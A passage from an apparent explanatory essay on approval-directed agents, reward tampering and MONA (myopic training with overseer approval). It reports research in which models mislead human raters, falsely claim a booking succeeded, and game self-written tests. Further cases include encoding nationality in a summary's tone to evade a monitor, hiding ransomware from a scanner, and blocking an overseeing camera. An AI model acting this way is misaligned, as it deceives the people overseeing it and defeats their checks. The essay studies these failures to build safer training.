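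The team also trained a tampering detector, penalised an ordinary reward-seeking agent when the detector fired, and ended the episode if the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. The decoupled agents did better, even though their overseer did not try to recognise tampering.

That overseer was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people could give ratings this good. Decoupling may even make rating harder, because a person has to imagine the results of an action the agent never took.

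The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, as Christiano's action X does. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings in particular. The lie about the fire is one example, because it makes the lie itself look responsible and leaving the button alone look careless.

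Christiano's arithmetic also applies here, where *h* is how often the agent lies during training. Training makes the lie rarer if *h* is below about 51%, because queries about leaving the button alone still earn more on average, and more common if *h* is above that. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their guarantee might survive if self-aggrandising actions were rare enough, and this example supports them. Even if a lie pushed its own rating to 1 and the honest rating to 0, training would make it more common only if the agent already lied about 47% of the time. But this threshold depends on how clearly the overseer prefers honesty. If he originally rated the two actions only 0.01 apart, training could make the same lie more common once the agent told it about 1% of the time.

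### What models learned from human ratings

Decoupling can't help if the ratings are wrong before anyone tampers with them. Researchers could study this problem in language models because developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

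In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected people's judgement of a model's work. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from reward models that imitated human judgements. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because people checking programs had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned bonuses for being right.

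The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

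The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on testing it instead. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem had failed the evaluators' first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

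The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so flaws in the reward seem to have caused the problem. The models had never encountered these evaluators, but the kinds of outputs that earned undeserved reward also misled the evaluators.

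*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also became more sycophantic, agreeing with users' political opinions however extreme.

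The model learned this behaviour even when only a few users rewarded it. When 2% of the simulated therapy users were open to manipulation, it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead.

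Most of these conversations ended after one or two replies, so the model could learn to manipulate without planning far ahead. Myopic training removes the reward for preparing to mislead someone later, but it still rewards a misleading answer if that answer is rated highly.

The booking and therapy cases call for different remedies. A traveller asked beforehand would presumably object to the agent lying about a failed booking, so an agent seeking his present approval would probably not lie. But the vulnerable therapy users wanted encouragement before they got it, so an agent seeking their present approval would still provide it, and that case needs a different overseer.

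Both experiments are from 2024. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and language models simulated the users in the second experiment. The results show that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters, but not how often the much stronger models of 2026 do so. They also don't show that the tested models wanted approval, since training can reinforce a misleading habit in a system that has no view about its raters.

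### Searching for the stand-in's mistakes

An agent with a fixed stand-in for its overseer can't gain by changing the overseer's mind, but it can still look for actions that he would misjudge. Yudkowsky gives the example of a proposal that the overseer, Hugh, mistakenly approves and that kills him. In 2022 Turner argued more generally against any agent that aims to find plans that a grader scores highly.

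He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. If the boy cares about her evaluation, he has a reason to search for anything that would fool his mental model of her, whether or not it involves schoolwork. A boy who cares about working hard might misjudge what counts as hard work, but he isn't trying to find such errors.

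In Turner's version, the grade could even be based on what Albert Einstein would think of a plan after long thought. Nobody can manipulate Einstein now, but the agent would still search for plans that would have fooled him. Seeking present approval therefore removes the agent's reason to change the overseer but leaves it a reason to exploit his errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter than the agent. He advised against trying to save the design by adding more graders or cleverer ones.

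He made a partial exception for approval-directed agents, because they search over single actions instead of whole plans. He expected the problem to be mild if the agent has only a handful of possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected a smart agent to find seriously deceptive ones. A 300-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10¹²⁰⁰ forms, and the overseer's judgement has to be reliable on whichever ones the agent searches.

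Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with successfully instilled values. The mother might instead produce a boy who values doing challenging things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Shah also argued that a grader only has to be robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its remaining errors, and that it can give low scores to plans it detects as attempts to trick it.

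Turner answered that the two agents would come up with different plans in the first place. An agent rewarded in training for high grades would have learned to think of plans such as studying how the grader works, while one rewarded for making diamonds would mostly think about diamonds. Shah agreed that training history would matter, but said that Turner then had to compare the agents' training histories, which his argument had not done.

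Turner is right about an agent that actually searches for the highest grade, because such a search makes any reachable error a target. Shah is right that this doesn't make the alternative easy to build. A developer choosing between them needs to know how large the errors will be in each case, and neither Turner nor Shah had measurements. Turner's objection is also to what an agent aims at, not to using ratings in training, so a developer could accept it and still train on ratings in the hope of producing an agent like the boy who cares about working hard.

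### Pride and the imagined overseer

Many people care what an imagined judge would think, though they don't usually search for whatever would most impress that judge. In Byrnes's example, Alex won't trick Hugh into praising him for honesty. The trick has high eventual approval because it would impress the real Hugh, but low present approval because Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it.

In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes attributes this to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls "Approval Reward". On his hypothesis, when Alex thinks of himself as honest, he feels a small burst of pride that grew out of his admiration for people like Hugh. He feels it while considering a plan, so it can discourage him from the trick before anything has happened to the real Hugh. Byrnes sees this as the human version of Demski's solution to the hard problem of wireheading.

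A commenter suggested a simpler explanation: if Hugh found out, he would turn against Alex. Alex would then be seeking eventual approval and allowing for the risk of discovery. Byrnes holds that pride can guide people even without that risk, and even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. Even if only a few people sometimes do this, a brain can work this way, and he can try to find out how.

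The example doesn't solve Turner's problem. Someone who is proud of his honesty and wants to tell a lie may persuade himself that it is only tact, and his imagined Hugh may accept the excuse. A more intelligent agent could be better at finding excuses. Another commenter said that people may behave well partly because their abilities are limited. If developers limited an AI's abilities to make it behave well, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit.

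The same commenter asked what would correct imagined approval when it diverged from what is good. A role model can be dead or fictional, and even a living one influences Alex only through what Alex believes about him. Byrnes did not propose a correction. Another reader suggested that an AI might take its pride from the approval of other copies of itself, whose values could drift together away from human values.

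The real Hugh could supply the missing correction, but that would make manipulation possible again. If the agent never updates its picture of him, it gains nothing by lying to him, but any mistake in the picture is permanent. If it updates on every rating he gives, he can correct its mistakes, but after the lie about the fire it will also learn that he likes agents to disable their buttons. Learning only from ratings that Hugh gives before it acts would stop an action from improving its own rating. A lie on Monday could still affect Tuesday's ratings, so the designers would also have to make sure that the agent gets no credit on Monday for that effect.

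## Can approval be kept independent of outcomes?

Under myopic training, which Uesato and colleagues used, an agent gets no credit for telling a lie on Monday that raises its ratings on Tuesday. The overseer has to judge an action's long-term effects before seeing them. Researchers have tested how well this works and what happens when the rating depends on the action's actual results.

### Why adding up ratings can fail

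Something close to an approval-directed agent existed five years before Christiano's essay. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watched an agent work and signaled approval or disapproval. The agent learned to predict this signal for each action and took the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not plan for future approval, because Knox and Stone assumed the trainer had already considered each action's long-term effects.

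In the 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined what happens when an agent does count later approval. They varied the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it. Only the immediate rating counts when γ = 0, while every future rating counts in full when γ = 1.

Trainers tend to praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive reward than negative. Suppose a trainer's ratings average 0.5 a step while the agent walks in a circle, and reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the session. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the agent earns as much from 20 steps of circling as from reaching the goal, and more if it keeps circling. Even with γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, compared with 10 for the goal. Knox and Stone called this the positive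 circuits problem.

They tested it with models of 19 trainers' ratings, in a task where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. The failing agents earned more predicted approval than agents that reached the top quickly.

Those trainers had rated an agent that used only immediate ratings, and they might have rated differently if it had looked further ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a simple maze under one of five discount factors. Success still fell as the discount factor rose.

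Knox and Stone (2014) later found that the problem shrinks, and sometimes disappears, if reaching the goal no longer ends the task. Adding up ratings failed in the earlier experiments because the praise stopped when the agent succeeded, so adding them up isn't always a mistake.

### How MONA removes credit for later rewards

Unlike the circling agents, which were not deceiving anyone, a more capable agent could use its early actions to make its later ones look better than they are. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a language model gives a convincing wrong answer. In multi-step reward hacking, two or more actions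 together earn a high reward that none of them would earn alone.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *aᵢ* in situation *sᵢ* that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for this action. The second is the expected total of all later rewards up to the last step, *T*, and it gives the agent credit now for anything that raises its rewards later. MONA drops the second term and replaces it with an overseer's forecast:

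$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Because training is myopic, the agent can learn to carry out long plans only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful.

For example, suppose an agent writes a progress report on Monday and submits its work on Tuesday. An honest report gets a reward of 0.90 and leads the overseer to inspect the work carefully, so the work gets 0.40. A misleading report gets 0.80 because the overseer finds it slightly vague, but he then inspects the wrong things and gives the work 0.95. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds both days' rewards, so it reinforces the misleading report, which totals 1.75 against 1.30 for the honest one. MONA evaluates the report on Monday's reward alone, so it reinforces the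 honest report, which got 0.90 against 0.80.

The overseer in this example only has to see no reason to prefer the report, and he never discovers that it was misleading. The main advantage claimed for the method is that it doesn't depend on this discovery, whereas the usual way to deal with reward hacking is to notice it and then change the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues give a more serious example, in which developers train an agent to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can send ransomware, and the developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code in what it sends. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransom still arrives later. With MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks compression is a good idea. This holds even if the overseer didn't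 think of the trick in advance.

They make the argument precise with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its objective by influencing that variable. In these diagrams, this is the case exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something in its objective.

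In the diagram for ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

All of those rewards are in the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from now until the end. Under MONA, the objective for this action contains only the current reward and the current approval. The only paths that reach it are

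$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^{I} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^{A}$$

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards, but still has one over the current state, reward and approval. It therefore gains nothing on Monday by preparing to deceive the overseer on Tuesday, but it gains by making Monday's action look better than it is. If the misleading report had earned 0.95 on Monday, MONA would have reinforced it too. Turner's objection to agents that search for a grader's mistakes still applies within each step.

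Developers can limit the remaining problem by choosing how much the agent does between ratings. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later events to the current approval. An overseer who waits to see what happens, or has other access to the results, adds such an arrow.

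### Writing tests and then passing them

In each of the paper's three environments, MONA and ordinary training used the same feedback on each step and differed only in how far later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. First, it wrote ten tests for a problem, which another model scored for validity and correctness. Then it wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. No score measured whether the tests covered the whole problem. The setup represents harder tasks in which people rely on an AI system to help define success.

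The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Every test was correct, and the program passed them all. Later in training, its programs returned a constant.

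The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and called Python's sorting function. It scored lower on the tests the models wrote for themselves, but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. These results come from ten runs of each method. Both models tried the trick during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its model never came across it.

A one-step version of the trick remained possible. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. MONA does not prevent this, and some models did it. People noticed the problem and fixed it in an ordinary way, with a penalty for long programs that removed the trick's advantage.

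### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The second environment tested whether a model would learn to hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a loan application and summarised it, then used only its summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised the summary for mentioning or hinting at the applicant's nationality. The model had no private place to write down its reasoning.

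The researchers invented the applications so that a model could score higher by using nationality. The correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses was correct only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

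With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The model's score fell sharply, so nationality was causing its decisions. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and changing the nationality made no difference. This held across five runs.

The model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary presented these figures as a very low ratio of debt to income, but when it described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little money left over. A person who read only one of the summaries would have had little reason to suspect that its tone depended on her nationality.

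In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still hid it in the tone, which suggests that the penalty wasn't what taught the model to hide nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, possibly because earlier safety training had discouraged open bias. It therefore rarely used nationality openly, and learned a hidden way to use it instead. If so, developers can't rule out encoded reasoning just by not training against a monitor, because an earlier stage of training could teach a model not to mention something that a later stage rewards it for using.

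The team also checked whether this was a multi-step hack. They gave the model's summaries to a frozen decision-maker, which training no longer changes, and compared its decisions with the trained model's own. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did almost as well, so the tone of a summary was enough to sway a reader that had never learned a code. Later, the trained model did much better than the frozen one with the same summaries because it had learned to write and read them together, which takes both steps.

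### Blocking the camera

Each episode in the first two environments had only two steps. Camera Dropbox, a simple grid world adapted from a 2015 example by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid pushes boxes into a hole and receives a reward of 1 for each. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should deliver only one box. But it can first block the camera's view with a box, then deliver both boxes. Each move reduces the reward by only 0.01, so even a detour of 20 moves loses 0.20 and gains an extra 1.

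The researchers could calculate approval exactly in this small world. They worked out the best strategy for delivering a single box, then scored each action by how well an agent following that strategy would do afterwards. With this approval and a planning horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box. With a longer horizon, it was more likely to block the camera.

They then added random noise to the approval, to represent an overseer with poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the more often an agent with a horizon of one step failed at the task. A longer horizon made up for this, because the agent could work out more of the plan itself. Even with a lot of noise, there was a range of horizons at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

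Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to deliver even one box, but it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval, so bad guidance can be worse than none. In another version, blocking the camera took two or three boxes, so the agent could safely use a longer horizon. Developers usually won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The trend also has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can find a good long-term plan by luck, and it could find a bad one the same way.

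In another test, the team used MONA to train a neural network that initially always blocked the camera. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to deliver one box, in about as many training steps as a network starting from scratch. This shows that MONA had removed the reward for the hack, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering it.

Camera Dropbox is still an easy test for approval, because the researchers calculated the approval from the behaviour they wanted. A real overseer wouldn't have that behaviour to work from.

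### When approval came from running the task forward

An overseer's forecast of whether an action will be useful may be wrong, so designers may want to check it against the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. Instead of having a model judge the summary, they gave the summary to the frozen decision-maker, let it accept or reject the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Training was still myopic, since the agent received no credit for its own later decisions. The frozen model also couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent.

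Reward hacking returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Changing the nationality on the applications affected the results, which confirmed that nationality was driving the decisions.

A hypothetical case shows how one training step can produce this. An English applicant earns more than she spends, so the frozen model rejects her 20% of the time when given a neutral summary, but 70% when given a gloomy one. Rejection is labeled correct in the data, so the average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the neutral summary and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the gloomy one.

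| Source of approval | Neutral summary | Gloomy summary | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor looking for mentions of nationality | No penalty | No penalty | Neither |
| The result of the frozen model's decision | −0.6 | 0.4 | The gloomy summary |

The monitor doesn't detect the hidden signal in either row, and it is no better at judging tone than the frozen model. It protects the agent's training only because it gives the agent no incentive to send the signal. The second kind of approval rewards the signal's effect, even though nobody recognises the signal.

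Freezing the decision-maker removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but the agent can still gain by influencing the frozen model. In the causal diagram, the summary affects the frozen model's decision, the decision affects the result, and the result now affects the current approval. Myopic training can't remove the incentive to influence the frozen model, because the result is part of the immediate reward.

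Decoupled approval has a similar limit. If the overseer rates proposed actions by simulating their results, an action whose simulated result looks good will still get a high rating.

### Why a perfect forecast would not help

An overseer could cause the same problem without running anything, if his forecasts were accurate enough. Suppose he gives each action an approval equal to the total reward that the best possible policy would earn afterwards. If V* is that total, with no discounting, the MONA objective becomes

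$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{i+1})\right]$$

If approval is a forecast of the most reward the agent could get from each action onward, an agent that always takes the most approved action follows the best possible policy for the original reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove this to show that MONA can, in principle, match the performance of ordinary training. But if the original reward has a flaw, the best policy for it exploits that flaw, as when the agent blocks the camera in Camera Dropbox. The team avoided this by forecasting how well the intended behaviour would do instead of how much reward the agent could get.

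The overseer therefore has to judge why an action would lead to a high reward, as well as whether it would. He won't reward a gloomy summary if he can't see how it would help, and he can mark it down if he sees that the tone reveals nationality. The danger is a forecast that correctly predicts a high reward without showing that the reward comes from a hack.

A prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen, could produce forecasts of this kind. In the loan environment, traders might notice that the tone reveals nationality and bet that the decision will earn a high reward. The overseer would see a high price and approve the summary without learning that its tone reveals nationality.

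In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah nevertheless listed a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval, along with large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research. One reader objected that people often can't tell the reasons behind a market's prediction, and that traders might correctly guess that a plan will work without anyone understanding how. The team agreed that if a market were used, it would no longer be accurate to say that individual people understand the strategy.

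The paper gives six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help him finish the task himself | The agent can use only plans he could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does | He may overrate actions that look useful |
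| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a market | The predictor may foresee a hack and not mention it |
| Finishes the task himself, in reality or a simulator, and uses the result | The agent may nudge him into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Most hacks that work in the simulator will earn approval |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality | This is equivalent to ordinary training |

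The main language-model experiments used the second method. The frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth, except that a model takes the overseer's place. Nobody has yet compared all six methods in a realistic setting, so the ranking of those between the extremes is based mostly on reasoning about incentives.

Complete independence from results would also make some simple jobs awkward. A reader of the blog post asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, worried that the agent would learn actions that look good to its judges but don't get anything done. Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that an overseer might wrongly approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table, but would then approve of going back. He expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

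Shah also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, because this seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. The causal diagrams imply that it would also give the agent an incentive to control that result. This incentive matters little if the result is a web page that the overseer can read, but it would matter more if one action could change what he sees on the screen or what he believes. The safe amount of feedback therefore depends on what the agent can do in a single step.

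### Learning the approval from examples

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that would be impossible in most real tasks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. Heath first examined the original team's released data from training neural networks in this environment. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These results confirm the published comparison but don't independently replicate it, because they come from the original team's data.

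For his own experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled situations and actions. One predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it would hack. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second, so an action with a 0.6 chance of leading to intended behaviour and a 0.1 chance of a hack would receive an approval of 0.5.

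| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run by Heath | 0% | 11.9% |

None of Heath's runs with learned approval went back to frequent hacking. The best run never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Hacking required delivering two boxes, and an agent that rarely delivers even one has little opportunity to do that. The 0% hacking rate is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

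The runs were also very short. Heath trained his best agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, learned to block the camera, or both. Heath says the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

Another difficulty is that his classifiers had to be trained on examples that a person or a rule had already labelled as hacks. Labelling is easy in Camera Dropbox, where a program can count the boxes. But MONA is appealing because it should work when the overseer can't recognise the hack, and an approval model trained on labelled hacks might miss those that nobody had thought to label.

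### How far the results reach

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that removing credit for later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack in an environment designed so that ordinary training leads to one, provided that the approval doesn't itself depend on the results. The language model experiments had only two steps, and the longer experiments used a small grid. The researchers also chose these environments because hacks were likely to appear in them and easy to measure.

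Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment that did not work out. They expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning a series of auctions at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, and one pair signalled through the size of their opening bids. But the agents always went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The team suspects that the training set-up was at fault.

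The theorem is about what training rewards, and doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. Every step towards a harmful result might look sensible to the overseer at the time. An agent could also have goals that differ from its reward, and take a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this as a reasonable concern, although the training doesn't reward such behaviour.

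None of the environments included an off button or resources that an agent could accumulate, so the evidence about shutdown is indirect. In the off-button example, if the reward for the task comes at a later step, it can affect a MONA agent's training only through the overseer's approval. An overseer who bases approval on an accurate forecast of how many tasks will get done would therefore restore the incentive to disable the button.

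## Does training produce agents that evaluate actions?

Methods such as MONA control which behaviour is rewarded during training. They don't directly control how the trained network chooses its actions, and two networks that choose in different ways can earn the same rewards.

Suppose developers train two copies of an agent on an overseer's ratings, and both leave their off buttons alone throughout training. The first copy has learned an aversion to disabling off buttons. The second wants to finish as many tasks as possible, and behaves well because it expects the developers to retrain it if it doesn't. Both receive a rating of 0.90 every time, so training doesn't favour either of them. They would act differently only in a situation unlike training, such as one where the second copy could disable its button undetected.

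### Long plans from short-term rewards

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that rating each action separately would not stop an agent from planning for distant outcomes. For the agent to be useful, its overseer has to base the ratings partly on where each action will lead. The agent can then earn high ratings by predicting those consequences itself. For example, if an overseer rates chess moves by how much they help to win the game, a network that looks many moves ahead will earn high ratings, even though it receives each rating immediately after the move.

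Ngo supported this with a mathematical equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action *a* in situation *s*. There is always a reward function for which a long-term planner would value each action at exactly M(s, a):

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here *s′* is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The reward is the approval of the action minus γ times the highest approval available in *s′*. For a planner that adds up its rewards over time, later rewards add back the subtracted amount, so the total is M(s, a).

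In the off-button example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the best rating available at the next step is 0.90 whatever the agent does now. Leaving the button alone then earns a reward of 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09, while disabling it earns 0.05 − 0.81 = −0.76. The planner adds the 0.81 it expects from later steps and gets totals of 0.90 and 0.05, the original ratings, so it makes the same choice as an agent that maximizes only the immediate rating.

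Turner replied that this equivalence proves too much, because such a reward function exists for any way of scoring actions, even a random one, and random scores give an agent no particular reason to seek power. He said that an argument about approval has to use facts about how overseers give it. He is right about the equivalence, but Ngo's main argument does rely on the fact that an overseer can't train a competent agent without considering what its actions lead to.

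Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel but submits only one paragraph at a time, too little to manipulate anyone by itself. The agent plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, and the propaganda he predicts sways him to rate it slightly higher. Training then reinforces the planning that produced the paragraph.

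The overseer might avoid being swayed by the propaganda by predicting the book only roughly. Ngo answered that the overseer would then be unable to rate other plans that depend on details. For example, an agent building a rocket may have to make particular nuts and bolts months before it uses them, and an overseer who can't foresee their use can't reward the agent for making the right ones. Ngo thought it possible, but unlikely, that an overseer could predict enough to supervise the rocket without predicting enough to be swayed by the propaganda. In the MONA experiments, overseers gave useful ratings without foreseeing the hack, but the language model tasks had only two steps.

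Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the next step, but he defended it because of what it rewards. If designers make a small mistake in a reward for outcomes, a disastrous plan may earn the most reward. A small mistake in an overseer's approval is less likely to have this effect, because the overseer would have to approve of the disastrous steps themselves. Shah's example was a boat-racing agent that went round in circles to collect points, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

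Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions according to how many berries he expects them to produce, the agent will learn to acquire whatever helps it collect more. Shah said the overseer would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who noticed this could also penalise it under ordinary training.

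They agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating the results. Shah thought people usually judge actions in other ways. For example, most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, and he doubted that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. If he is right, human ratings contain information about actions that a reward for results leaves out. Myopic training would then reward restraint and give no extra credit for what a plan achieves later, but an agent could still learn restraint as a means to another goal.

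### Selection outside the training step

Whether training gives credit for later results also depends on the setup around it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can make their future inputs easier to deal with. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like or by making them more predictable.

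One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should still defect.

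Simple learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth of them with copies of the best. No learner received credit for its later rewards, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that tended to cooperate were more likely to have cooperated on the previous move, which raised their scores when the program chose which ones to copy.

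Q-learning, a common method, failed in three out of five runs without any such selection, and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the rewards that have followed it. The agent usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, which gives −0.5. Defecting can then seem no better than cooperating, even though it would bring a higher reward at any given moment.

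Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy in moving the learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in the simple tests, but it did not work in a simulated news service. There, population-based training improved recommenders' accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further.

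These learners were very small, and in the main version of the game the policy had only one parameter. They are poor evidence of how a language model would behave, but they show that a discount factor of 0 isn't enough to make training myopic. A company that trains twenty models myopically and releases the one whose users are happiest after a month is also selecting for long-term effects. MONA's theorem covers the training of a single agent, so it doesn't apply to the company's choice among the twenty.

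### Training on rewards and training for neutrality

A direct test of how training affects instrumental behaviour would train some copies of a model on outcomes and others on human ratings, then compare how often they resist shutdown or gather resources. Two experiments from 2026 address parts of this question.

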